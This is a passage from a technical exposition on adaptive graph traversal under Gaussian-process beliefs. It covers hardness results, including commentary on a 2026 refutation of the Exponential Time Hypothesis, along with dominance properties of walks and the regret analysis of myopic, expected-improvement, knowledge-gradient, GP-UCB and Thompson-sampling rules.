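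$$a_u=\max\{0,\;r_u+R(u)-2c_u\}.$$

The clairvoyant makes every profitable round trip, and may replace one of them with a final trip from which it does not return:

$$R(v)=\sum_u a_u,\qquad Q(v)=R(v)+\max\Big\{0,\;\max_u\big[r_u+Q(u)-c_u-a_u\big]\Big\}.$$

Both quantities are 0 at a leaf, so a single pass from the leaves to the root solves the problem. Cycles make the problem hard because they create more than one route to a node and more than one route back.

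### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Calling a problem NP-hard is a weaker claim than saying it takes exponential time. Even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem might have an algorithm that takes about $2^{\sqrt n}$ steps, which is only about 215 steps for 60 nodes. Researchers used a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to rule out such algorithms.

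The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables satisfies a list of clauses. Each clause offers up to three alternatives, such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_4$ is false or $x_7$ is true", and at least one of them must hold. According to the hypothesis, there is some $\delta>0$ such that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{\delta n})$ steps. In January 2026, Nederlof could still write that an algorithm taking $2^{o(n)}$ steps for any problem in the survey would refute it. (The notation $o(n)$ means a quantity that becomes negligible relative to $n$ as $n$ grows.)

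In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm, up to a polynomial factor, as

$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$, though only just. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) independently refutes the hypothesis with an algorithm that one of the company's internal models found on October 16 without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation existed by late November.

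Theorems of the form "if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, this problem takes at least so many steps" are still correct, but they are no longer a reason to believe their conclusions. The claim that planning the best route takes exponential time therefore needs a different argument. The conclusions may still be true. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, whose best known algorithm still takes roughly $2^n$ steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT requires too many variables.

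There are $n!$ orders in which to visit $n$ cities, so a formula that spells out the order needs about $n\log n$ true-or-false variables. With that many variables, the exponent in OpenAI's bound is about $n\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n$, which is worse than $n$. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in other problems, most of which require the chosen nodes to form a connected network. The natural way to express connectedness also takes about $n\log n$ variables.

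Algorithms for related routing problems also still take exponential time on sparse maps. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (Gaspers, 2026) considers the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks for a closed tour through every node, on graphs where no node has more than three neighbours. The fastest known algorithm, a randomised one that Gaspers published the month after the refutation, takes $O(1.1312^n)$ steps. This grows from about 200,000 for 100 nodes to about $10^{53}$ for 1,000.

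A weaker assumption can also support many of the old lower bounds. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which holds that for every $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length $L$ in $O(2^{L^{1-\varepsilon}})$ steps. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this. On planar graphs, such as street maps without bridges or tunnels, the old hypothesis ruled out finding Hamiltonian cycles in $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$ steps, up to polynomial factors. The Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$. This bound is only slightly weaker, but it also depends on an unproved assumption.

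The refutation makes no practical difference to anyone planning a route today. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation also doesn't affect the repaired proof above, because that proof converts one problem into another without assuming anything about exponential time. The clairvoyant's problem is still NP-hard, and whether P equals NP is still open.

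### Preparing for every reading

The traveller must choose a route and decide how to change it in response to what it finds. Suppose it always has four untried moves, and we round its readings so that each move reveals one of five rewards and one of five costs, which gives 25 possible outcomes per move. Over ten moves the traveller has about a million routes ($4^{10}$), but it could end up in any of $(4\times25)^{10}=10^{20}$ belief states. Even one complete policy for ten moves has to specify what to do in about four trillion situations.

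The actual readings are continuous, so even these figures describe only an approximation. A computer also usually can't treat different histories as the same, because when rewards are correlated, each reading can shift the estimates at every other node. When options are independent, an agent can sometimes evaluate them one at a time and solve the problem exactly.

Results on the Canadian traveller problem suggest that computing only the traveller's next move can be just as hard as writing out a whole policy. In the stochastic version, a driver knows the map and the cost of every road, but snow may have blocked some of the roads. The driver knows each road's probability of being blocked, but learns whether it is blocked only on reaching one end of it. The driver aims to get to a given destination at the lowest expected cost.

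*Complexity of Canadian Traveler Problem Variants* (Fried, Shimony and colleagues, 2012) proves that this problem is PSPACE-complete and that even finding the best first move is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the input's size, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger.

The proof starts from formulas such as "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$ there is an $x_4$ such that all these clauses hold". Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The problem resembles a game in which the "for every" variables are drawn at random and a player sets each of the others after seeing the values drawn so far.

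Fried and colleagues first turn this game into a map on which the conditions of different roads may depend on one another. For each "for every" variable, the driver comes to a fork where snow has blocked one of two roads, each with probability one half. For each "there is" variable, both roads are open and the driver chooses. Taking one road sets the variable to true, and taking the other sets it to false. For each clause that this setting satisfies, the driver sees along the way whether a side road belonging to that clause is open. The side roads belonging to a clause are either all open or all blocked.

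Near the destination, the driver must choose between two final routes, one free and one costing 1. Which one is free depends on whether the number of clauses with open side roads is odd or even. The driver knows which to take only after seeing a side road for every clause, and otherwise has to guess.

The start also has a direct road to the destination with a very small cost $h$. If the formula is true, the driver can be certain to see every clause, so entering the network costs nothing and is the best first move. If the formula is false, every policy sometimes ends in a guess. With $n$ variables, half of them set by chance, the expected cost of entering the network is then at least $2^{-n/2-1}$. Fried and colleagues set $h$ below this figure, so the direct road is better when the formula is false. Choosing the right first move is therefore equivalent to deciding whether the formula is true.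 They then extend the result to roads whose conditions are independent, by adding small networks that make the cost of leaving the intended route too high.

If the driver knew which roads were open, the problem would be an ordinary shortest-path problem, which computers solve efficiently. It is harder only because the driver must set out before knowing which roads are open and adjust the route after learning more.

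The proof does not carry over directly to Gaussian processes. In the version with dependent roads, a driver who knows the condition of all but one clause learns nothing about which final route is free, but can be certain after learning the last one. Jointly normal quantities cannot behave like this, because if one of them is uncorrelated with each of several others, observing all the others together still reveals nothing about it. The version with independent roads avoids this problem, but it relies on a fixed destination and on roads being either open or blocked, and neither holds for the traveller with Gaussian process beliefs.

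Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, study an agent that chooses $k$ observations in advance, sees the results and then acts. For example, a doctor may order several tests before choosing a treatment. The value of a set of observations is the expected utility of the best action after seeing them. Krause and Guestrin prove that finding the most valuable set is $\mathrm{NP}^{\mathrm{PP}}$-complete, even when the variables are discrete and form a polytree, a network with no loops.

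This class lies between NP and PSPACE. Roughly, the NP part corresponds to choosing the set and the PP part to averaging over its exponentially many possible results. The averaging is hard by itself. Krause and Guestrin show that calculating the value of a given set is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem, even in a naive Bayes model, where the observations are independent given one hidden cause. Updating beliefs in such a model is easy, but calculating the value requires finding the best response to every combination of results and averaging over them, even though the agent responds only once, at the end.

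They also give efficient exact algorithms for chains, in which each variable depends directly only on its neighbours in a line. These algorithms find either the best fixed set of observations or the best plan for choosing each observation based on earlier ones. They work because observing one point makes the two sides of the chain independent, which splits the problem in two. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel does not split this way even along a line, because readings beyond the nearest ones still affect the estimate.

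The hardness result, like the one for the Canadian driver, does not apply directly to Gaussian processes. It concerns discrete variables, and averages over normal variables are sometimes much simpler to compute. In the earlier example of two nodes in a row, a standard formula gave the value of the second step as 1.15, with no need to list the possible rewards.

One recent hardness result does concern Gaussian processes. *Informative Path Planning with Gaussian Processes* (Jakkala, Wakulicz and colleagues, 2026) studies how to find the lowest-cost path along which a robot can take enough readings to bring the posterior variance at every point of interest below a chosen threshold. It shows that the approximation guarantee of an existing algorithm, GreedyCover, matches the problem's hardness-of-approximation limit. Such a limit, which usually depends on an assumption like P ≠ NP, bounds how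 close to optimal any efficient algorithm can guarantee to get, so even a nearly optimal path can be hard to find.

But this robot has no reason to adapt, since the posterior variance does not depend on the values it measures. The result therefore concerns the difficulty of choosing a route on a known map. Together, these papers show that adapting to observations can make an easy problem very hard, and that planning with Gaussian processes can be hard even without adaptation. The repaired proof shows that the traveller's problem is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve it exactly on every map unless P equals NP. These papers do not show that it is PSPACE-hard. NP-hardness does not rule out useful approximations, and some lookahead methods come with guarantees.

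### Walks that can never be best

A planner can skip some walks. Caballero and colleagues prove several dominance properties, which identify walks that a clairvoyant can always improve on. For example, the best walk never repeats a circuit, because the second lap costs money, collects nothing and ends where it began. It also never includes two circuits from the same node if the larger one visits every node of the smaller one and more, because the clairvoyant would do better to take only the larger.

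A third property concerns bridges, meaning edges whose removal would cut the graph in two. The best walk crosses a bridge at most twice. Suppose a walk crosses bridge $e$ three times, with $w_1$ and $w_3$ the parts on the near side and $w_2$ and $w_4$ the parts on the far side:

$$w_1,\;e,\;w_2,\;e,\;w_3,\;e,\;w_4.$$

The clairvoyant can finish everything on the near side before crossing:

$$w_1,\;w_3,\;e,\;w_2,\;w_4.$$

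The new walk visits the same nodes with two fewer crossings. In a tree every edge is a bridge, so the best walk has at most twice as many steps as the tree has edges. These properties help more on some maps than on others. The five-node map has no bridges, so the bridge property eliminates nothing there.

The proof for bridges rearranges a walk whose rewards the clairvoyant already knows. A traveller that is still learning may be unable to rearrange its walk in this way, because it may decide to visit $w_3$ because of something it found in $w_2$.

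In one example, four nodes L, A, B and R lie in a row, and the traveller starts at A. It knows that the edge costs are 6 between L and A, 1 between A and B, and 8 between B and R. It expects a reward of 5 at each of the other three nodes, with a standard deviation of 10. The kernel is squared-exponential with a length scale of 1, and B, L and R have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2 respectively. A reading at B is therefore quite informative about L (a correlation of 0.61) but only slightly informative about R (0.14). L and R also have a correlation of 0.61.

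At first, going to L would lose 1 on average and going to B would gain 4, so the traveller goes to B. Suppose the reward at B is 20. The estimate for L rises to 14.1, and getting there costs 7, so the trip is now worthwhile. The estimate for R rises only to 7.0, which is less than the cost of 8. The traveller therefore goes back across the bridge between A and B and on to L.

Suppose the reward at L is 30. The estimate for R then rises to 20.2, which exceeds the cost of 15 for the whole journey from L to R, so the traveller crosses the bridge a third time. The Bellman recursion confirms that each of these choices is optimal. Someone who knew the outcomes in advance and wanted to visit all three nodes would go to L first and cross the bridge only once, reducing the total cost by 2. But going to L first was a poor choice given what the traveller knew before seeing B.

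The property about nested circuits has a similar problem, since the traveller may learn from the smaller circuit that the larger one is worth taking. The ban on repeating a circuit still holds for a learner, because a second lap over the same edges and nodes reveals nothing new. Caballero and colleagues use the dominance properties to discard candidate routes when planning from current estimates, which is valid if the estimated costs are positive. But applying the limit on bridge crossings to the traveller's whole journey would exclude the best policy in this example.

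## Rules that look one step ahead: expected gain, value of information and upper-confidence bounds

Because the best policy is so hard to compute, the traveller needs a heuristic, a rule that is quick to apply and usually does well. With the quickest heuristics, the traveller looks only one step ahead, scoring each available action and taking the one with the highest score. Some scores include only the action's immediate gain, while others add a bonus for what the traveller would learn from it.

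### The myopic policy

Caballero and colleagues use the myopic policy as their baseline. It takes the action with the highest expected immediate net gain:

$$J^{M}(S_t)=\arg\max_{j\in\mathcal N(i_t)\cup\{i_t\}}\mathbb E\big[g(S_t,j)\big].$$

This expectation depends only on the posterior means of the rewards and costs. The traveller updates its estimates after every move, but it never chooses a move for the information it would gain.

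On the five-node map, all four neighbours of node 1 start with the same expected gain, $63.26-6.75=56.51$. The traveller in the experiment went to node 5 and found a reward of 61.36. Node 2 has the same features, so the traveller now knew that its reward was also 61.36. The estimate for node 3 was slightly higher, at 62.1, so the traveller went there next and found 74.78. By then the estimate for node 4 had fallen to 58.0, so the traveller chose node 2 and stopped there. Its walk, 1-5-3-2, has a net gain of 175.16, about 80 per cent of the clairvoyant's.

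It stopped because node 2 has no edge to node 4. Every neighbour of node 2 was a node it had already visited, so every move would cost something and pay nothing at once, and the myopic policy prefers the 0 from staying put. Yet the walk back through node 1 to node 4 would have added

$$-3.16+(44.00-3.16)=37.68.$$

By the traveller's own estimates, the trip was worth about $58.0-2\times6.75=44.5$, so better information would not have helped. The myopic policy does not choose the trip because the first step alone is a loss.

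Caballero and colleagues suggest that the myopic policy may suit dense networks, where planning requires a lot of computation, or problems in which rewards greatly exceed costs. In a dense network, the traveller is less likely to end up surrounded by visited nodes. But when rewards are high, the traveller also loses more by stopping early, as happens here.

### Expected improvement

The myopic policy ignores the value of information. One way to include it is to estimate how much an observation would improve the agent's best later choice. This estimate is simplest when the agent can sample options at will and keeps only its best result at the end.

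Let $b$ be the best result so far, and let the agent's belief about an untried option be normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Trying the option improves the final outcome by $f-b$ if its value $f$ exceeds $b$, and by nothing otherwise. The average of this quantity is the option's expected improvement. Writing $f=\mu+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, and $z=(\mu-b)/\sigma$, the improvement is positive when $Z>-z$, so

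$$EI=\int_{-z}^{\infty}(\mu-b+\sigma u)\,\varphi(u)\,du=(\mu-b)\,\Phi(z)+\sigma\,\varphi(z).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. *Regret Bounds for Expected Improvement Algorithms in Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2022) derives the same form with an extra factor that scales the standard deviation.

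For the earlier option with a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 10, against a best result of 60, the formula gives $-5\times0.309+10\times0.352\approx1.98$. It also gave the 1.15 for the second step in the earlier example of two nodes in a row, where $b$ was the known cost of 6 because the traveller could choose not to go on.

Frazier (2018) observes in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* that expected improvement tends to be larger where the estimate is high and where the uncertainty is large. It is zero at points the agent has already sampled without noise. The rule therefore explores without a separate exploration setting. It is optimal if the agent has one evaluation left and must keep a point it has sampled. When evaluations have different costs, adjusting expected improvement for those costs gives an index rule.

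### The knowledge gradient

Sampling one point can also reveal that another point is good. Expected improvement ignores this benefit, because it counts only the value at the sampled point. The knowledge gradient counts it by letting the agent finish with whichever option has the highest posterior mean, sampled or not. *Efficient computation of the Knowledge Gradient for Bayesian Optimization* (2022) defines it as the expected rise in the peak of the posterior mean:

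$$KG(x)=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'}\mu_{n+1}(x')\,\Big|\,x_{n+1}=x\Big]-\max_{x'}\mu_n(x').$$

Suppose an agent already has an option worth exactly 10. Site Y has an estimate of 9 and site X an estimate of 4, each with a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.9. X has almost no chance of beating 10, so its expected improvement is about 0.001. But a noise-free reading at X shifts the estimate for Y with a standard deviation of 1.8, which may raise it above 10. The knowledge gradient of X is therefore about 0.33, not far below the 0.40 for Y. If X has a much lower sampling cost, the agent should start there.

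The knowledge gradient is never negative, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. It is harder to calculate than expected improvement because the maximum over $x'$ is inside the average over possible readings. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (2026) lists the usual approximations, which either reduce the domain to a finite grid or average over simulated readings.

In these definitions the agent earns nothing until it has finished sampling. An agent that also earns from each action has to count the immediate gain. If it has $n$ rounds left after this one, a natural score is

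$$\mu(x)+n\,KG(x),$$

which treats the current observation as the last one that will teach it anything. In the opening drilling example, one well remains after the first. A first well in B raises the expected value of the best later choice from 10 to 12.5, so B scores $9+2.5=11.5$ and A scores 10. The difference of 1.5 is exactly the gap between the two strategies' expected totals.

Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, study the version with a final choice. The knowledge gradient is optimal when one measurement remains, or for any number of measurements when there are only two options. It also finds the best option as the number of measurements grows without limit. In other cases it can be suboptimal, because the value of information does not always diminish.

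For example, suppose the agent can choose between a safe option worth 0 and an uncertain one with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, and each reading of the uncertain option has noise with standard deviation 5. One reading is worth only about 0.0003, because it is so noisy that it would hardly ever change the agent's choice. Twenty-five readings are worth about 0.10, or roughly twelve times as much per reading. If each reading costs 0.002, the agent should plan to take all 25, but a rule that evaluates one reading at a time takes none, because the first is worth less than it costs.

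Wang and Powell show that the knowledge gradient would achieve at least 63 per cent of the best policy's value if further evidence could never make an observation more valuable. They prove that with independent normal priors and noisy readings, this condition always fails for some sequence of observations. In their experiments the knowledge gradient did well, especially in early rounds, but no rule was best on every class of problem.

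The traveller's later choice is a route, so computing the knowledge gradient would require finding the best route for every possible reading. *Information Collection on a Graph* studies an easier problem, in which the agent measures edges of its choice without having to walk to them, and then picks a path. It derives a knowledge gradient rule for this problem that is easy to compute.

### A score from a confidence bound

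Upper-confidence rules score each option by a value it could plausibly have, without calculating what information is worth. Srinivas and colleagues derive GP-UCB, an upper-confidence rule for Gaussian process beliefs, from the tails of the normal distribution.

After $t-1$ noisy readings, the agent's belief about $f(x)$ is normal with mean $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$. A normal variable lies more than $c$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-c^2/2}$. Let $c=\sqrt{\beta_t}$ and let $D$ be a finite set of $|D|$ options. Then the probability that at least one option lies outside its band in round $t$ is at most

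$$|D|\,e^{-\beta_t/2}.$$

The agent wants every band to hold in every round with probability at least $1-\delta$. Srinivas and colleagues achieve this with

$$\beta_t=2\log\!\left(\frac{|D|\,t^2\pi^2}{6\delta}\right),$$

which makes the chance of a failure in round $t$ at most $6\delta/(\pi^2t^2)$. Since the sum of $1/t^2$ over all rounds is $\pi^2/6$, the chances add up to at most $\delta$. The agent then takes the option with the highest upper end of its band:

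$$x_t=\arg\max_{x\in D}\;\mu_{t-1}(x)+\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

An option can score highly because the agent expects a high reward from it or knows little about it. If the reward is high, the agent has chosen well. If the reward is lower than expected, the option's estimated mean and its uncertainty both fall, so the agent is less likely to choose it again.

With 1,000 options and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives a large bonus of 4.4 standard deviations in the first round, rising to 6.9 in the thousandth. Adding up the failure probabilities is cautious because it treats errors at neighbouring points as separate risks, even though they tend to occur together. Srinivas and colleagues found that dividing $\beta_t$ by five improved the results in simulations of this size. This lowers the bonus to about 2.0 standard deviations in the first round and 3.1 in the thousandth.

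### Why regret grows slowly

The regret theorem depends on how much the agent could possibly learn. For $T$ readings with noise variance $\sigma^2$ at a set of points $A$, the information gain is $\tfrac12\log\det(I+\sigma^{-2}K_A)$, where $K_A$ holds the prior covariances among those points. It measures how far the readings reduce the agent's uncertainty about the function. Let $\gamma_T$ be the largest information gain that any $T$ readings can provide. If $f$ is a draw from a Gaussian process with mean zero and prior variances of at most 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

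$$R_T\le\sqrt{C_1\,T\,\beta_T\,\gamma_T}\quad\text{for all }T\ge1,\qquad C_1=\frac{8}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}.$$

The proof starts from the rounds in which every band holds. The chosen option has the highest upper bound, so its upper bound is at least that of the best option $x^*$, which is at least $f(x^*)$. The true value of the chosen option cannot be below the lower end of its own band. The regret in that round is therefore at most the width of the band:

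$$r_t\le2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t).$$

A bad choice is possible only when the agent is very uncertain about the option it takes, and in that case the reading teaches it a lot. The information gain makes this exact, because for the points the agent actually samples it equals

$$\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\!\big(1+\sigma^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)\big).$$

This sum is at most $\gamma_T$, which bounds the sum of the variances $\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t)$. The sum of the squared regrets is therefore at most $C_1\beta_T\gamma_T$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $R_T^2\le T\sum r_t^2$, and the theorem follows.

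How fast regret can grow depends on the kernel. If the options are independent, $\gamma_T$ is roughly proportional to their number, because the agent must learn about each one separately. With a squared-exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, the agent also learns about nearby points from each reading, and $\gamma_T$ grows only as $(\log T)^{d+1}$. Average regret then tends to zero even when the agent can choose from a continuous range of points. Srinivas and colleagues prove the continuous case by applying the argument to an ever finer grid and using the function's smoothness between grid points.

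They also prove a bound for any fixed function that is smooth enough as measured by the kernel, whether or not it is a typical draw from the prior. This gives some protection against a wrong prior, but it requires a much larger bonus and still depends on a kernel that describes the function's smoothness correctly.

The theorem establishes how fast regret can grow, but its numerical bound can be weak. With 1,000 options, prior variance 1, noise variance 0.025 and $\delta=0.1$, sampling a single option 1,000 times already gives an information gain of 5.3, so $\gamma_{1000}$ is at least that large. The bound on average regret after 1,000 rounds is then at least 0.73 prior standard deviations per round, far more regret than one would hope for.

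Iwazaki (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization*, improves the rate by looking at where the agent samples. The original proof allows for the most informative set of $T$ points, which would be spread over the whole domain, but GP-UCB increasingly samples near the maximum. If every sample were at the maximum, the information gain would be only $\tfrac12\ln(1+T/\sigma^2)$.

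Iwazaki shows that the actual samples come close enough to this extreme to reduce the squared-exponential bound from order $\sqrt{T(\ln T)^{d+2}}$ to order $\sqrt T\,\ln T$. In five dimensions, the logarithmic factor drops from $(\ln T)^{3.5}$ to $\ln T$. For Matérn kernels with smoothness parameter $\nu$, the bound improves to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, if $\nu>2$ and $2\nu+d\le\nu^2$. Iwazaki cites a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ in one dimension, so no algorithm can do much better at least in that case.

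These improvements concern only the dependence on $T$. The constants may grow quickly with the number of dimensions, and they depend on the function's shape, such as how far its highest peak stands above the second highest. The result holds with high probability and does not bound expected regret. Iwazaki analyses the same rule with the same bonus, so the agent needs no new information.

### Thompson sampling

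In each round of Thompson sampling, the agent draws a function at random from its posterior and chooses the option with the highest value under that function. It therefore chooses each option with the probability that the option is the best one, given its beliefs. The agent sometimes explores an option with a mediocre estimate but wide uncertainty, because that option can have the highest value in the draw. Unlike GP-UCB, Thompson sampling has no $\beta_t$ to set. This is a practical advantage, because users of GP-UCB often tune the bonus to values that the theorems do not cover.

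Thompson sampling has an expected regret bound of order $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, up to logarithmic factors, much like GP-UCB's. Less was known about how often it performs badly. *On Regret Bounds of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Takeno and Iwazaki, 2026) proves both a limit and an improvement.

An example with two options shows the limit. Each has a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is one half. Suppose the true values are far above the prior mean, say 10 for the first option and 11 for the second, and the agent tries the first option first. After many readings, it is nearly sure that the first option's value is 10. But its estimate for the second is about 5, with a standard deviation of 0.87, so a draw from the posterior hardly ever favours the second option. The agent can lose 1 per round for a very long time. In GP-UCB, the bonus keeps growing with $t$,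 so the agent eventually tries the second option.

Takeno and Iwazaki prove that the regret in this example is at least $T/2$ with probability at least $c_1/T^{c_2}$, for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. Thompson sampling therefore cannot, in general, have a regret bound that depends on the failure probability $\delta$ only through $\log(1/\delta)$, as GP-UCB's does. This matters little in practice, because their proof has $c_2=17$, and $T^{-17}$ is $10^{-34}$ for 100 rounds.

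The improvement is a bound on the average squared regret, $\mathbb E[R_T^2]=O(T\gamma_T\log T)$. It follows that with probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{T\gamma_T\log T}{\delta}}.$$

Earlier bounds had $\delta$ rather than $\sqrt\delta$ in the denominator, so for a failure probability of 1 per cent the factor falls from 100 to 10. Takeno and Iwazaki also extend the $\sqrt T$ rate to Thompson sampling and relax Iwazaki's condition on Matérn kernels to $\nu>2$ for both rules. In two dimensions, a Matérn kernel with $\nu=2.5$ fails the old condition, since $2\nu+d=7$ exceeds $\nu^2=6.25$, but satisfies the new one. The exponent of $T$ in its regret bound drops from about 0.64 to 0.5. Neither result covers the popular choices $\nu=0.5$ and $\nu=1.5$.

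### A bonus based on variance

The upper-confidence rule in *Bayesian Graph Traversal* differs from GP-UCB in its bonus. Caballero and colleagues add a multiple of the variance of the net gain:

$$J^{UCB}(S_t\mid\lambda)=\arg\max_{j}\;\mathbb E[g(S_t,j)]+\lambda\operatorname{Var}[g(S_t,j)].$$

The variance for a new node across an untried edge is $\sigma_r^2+\sigma_c^2$, and a reward or cost that is already known adds nothing to it. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the myopic policy.

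This formula adds a mean in dollars to a variance in squared dollars, so the traveller's choice can depend on the currency unit. Suppose one option pays exactly 10 dollars, and another has a mean of 9 dollars and a standard deviation of 0.50 dollars. With $\lambda=1$, the scores in dollars are 10 and 9.25, so the traveller takes the first option. In cents, the scores are 1,000 and $900+2{,}500=3{,}400$, so the traveller takes the second. If the bonus is one standard deviation instead of the variance, the scores are 10 and 9.50 in dollars and 1,000 and 950 in cents, so the traveller takes the first option in either unit.

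The variance bonus also doesn't correspond to a fixed confidence level. It equals $\lambda\sigma$ standard deviations, so the confidence level falls as the agent becomes more certain. Keeping the same behaviour after a change of units would require rescaling $\lambda$.

The kernel's scale therefore matters. Caballero and colleagues specify a radial basis function kernel with a bandwidth of one and no separate signal variance, which by the usual convention means a variance of 1. On that reading, the bonus at $\lambda=1$ is at most 2, while rewards range from 44 to 75. If the signal variance for rewards were 129, the variance of the true values, the bonus for an untried node could exceed 129 and would outweigh the estimates.

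With $\lambda=1$, the traveller walked 1-3-5-2 for a net gain of 177.03, which is 1.07 per cent more than the myopic policy earned. The exploration bonus cannot explain the difference, although Caballero and colleagues attribute it to the rule's tendency to explore. At the start, the four neighbours have equal means and variances, so they tie under both rules for any value of $\lambda$, and the two travellers broke the tie differently. With unit variances, a myopic traveller that moves first to node 3 also walks 1-3-5-2, and an upper-confidence traveller that moves first to node 5 also walks 1-5-3-2.

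How the tie is broken matters more than which of the two rules is used. If either traveller happened to start with node 4, it would go on to visit all the others and earn at least 210. Comparing the rules with one run each on one map cannot separate the quality of a rule from this kind of luck.

A larger bonus does change the walk. Let $\lambda=10$, with unit variances, and let the traveller again begin with nodes 5 and 3. It already knows node 2's reward but is still uncertain about node 4's, so the bonus outweighs node 4's lower estimate and the traveller goes there. Returning from node 4 to node 1 has an expected cost of 6.75, but the edge is new and earns a bonus of 10, so the traveller crosses it. It can then reach node 2, which it visits next.

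By then it has visited every node, yet it still crosses the untried edge from node 2 to node 5, at a cost of 6.08 and for no reward. Its net gain is 206.2, much better than at $\lambda=1$. But the bonus led the traveller back to node 1 for a poor reason, since learning the cost of that edge was nearly useless. A bonus that ignores whether information would improve later decisions can also keep a traveller moving when it should stop. On larger graphs, the policy with the variance bonus sometimes did worse than the myopic policy.

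### Why the guarantees do not reach the traveller

Replacing the variance with the standard deviation would fix the units, but the regret theorem still would not apply. The theorem assumes that the agent can choose any option in any round. Its proof compares the chosen option's upper bound with that of the best option, and this comparison holds only if the best option was available. The traveller can choose only among the neighbours of its current node. At node 2, it may have a high upper bound for node 4 but be unable to reach it in one move.

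The theorem also assumes that an option gives its reward every time it is chosen. Under that assumption, choosing the best option in all 500 rounds on the five-node map would bring $500\times74.78=37{,}390$, while a clairvoyant who can collect each reward only once earns a net gain of about 220. Against that benchmark, even the clairvoyant's regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so no rule could make average regret vanish. A slow growth rate for regret would also mean little on a map with only four rewards to collect.

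Position alone is not fatal. Zhang, Johansson and Li (2022), in *Multi-armed Bandit Learning on a Graph*, study an agent that walks over a known graph and draws a fresh random reward on every visit, including repeat visits. Their algorithm calculates an upper-confidence value for every node in the graph, not just the neighbours. It then plans the route to the node with the highest value, choosing the route that passes through the most promising nodes on the way. After arriving, the agent stays until it has doubled its number of samples there, and then makes a new plan. The regret is of order

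$$\sqrt{|S|\,T\log T}+D\,|S|\log T,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of nodes and $D$ is the greatest distance between any two of them, in steps. The first term is close to what an agent free to jump between nodes would face. The second is the price of travel. It stays small because the doubling rule limits the number of trips to order $|S|\log T$, and each trip loses at most about $D$.

The argument from optimism also works when the agent can collect each reward only once. *Discovering Valuable Items from Massive Data* (2015) applies the GP-UCB score to a collection of items that the agent can select in any order, but only once each. The natural benchmark is then the total value of the $T$ best items. Until the agent has selected all of these, at least one is still available, and the item the agent selects must have an upper bound at least as high as that one's.

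Each of these proofs relies on a simplification that the other does without. In one, rewards repeat, so an agent that knows all the values only has to find a good route to the best node and stay there, which is a shortest-path problem. In the other, position does not matter, so the agent can take the items in order of value. For the traveller, rewards do not repeat and position matters, which makes planning NP-hard even when all the values are known. An upper-confidence score for each node is not enough to determine which sequence of nodes to visit.

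The theorems above also assume noisy readings, whereas the traveller's readings have no noise. Takeno and Iwazaki point out that researchers treat the noise-free case separately, with different proofs.

### Where any action is available at any time

In a laboratory, the theorem's assumptions are often reasonable. Yu and colleagues describe materials problems with 5 to 15 design variables, such as composition, processing temperature and annealing time, where one experiment can take days or weeks and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars. A chemist can usually try any recipe next, whatever the last one was, and can repeat a recipe that worked. A one-step rule then suits the problem well. It needs only a posterior mean and standard deviation for each candidate, and calculating these takes negligible time and money compared with running an experiment.

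Yu and colleagues also describe AntBO, a system that searches for antibodies by choosing a short sequence of amino acids that determines much of how the antibody binds. There are far too many possible sequences to test them all. AntBO chooses only sequences similar to known antibodies that could be developed into drugs. This limit comes from the chemistry of the candidates and does not require the system to pass through poor sequences to reach good ones.

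The regret theorem also applies to chemists who care only about the best recipe they find. The gap between that recipe and the best possible one cannot exceed the average regret, so if average regret tends to zero, the gap does too.

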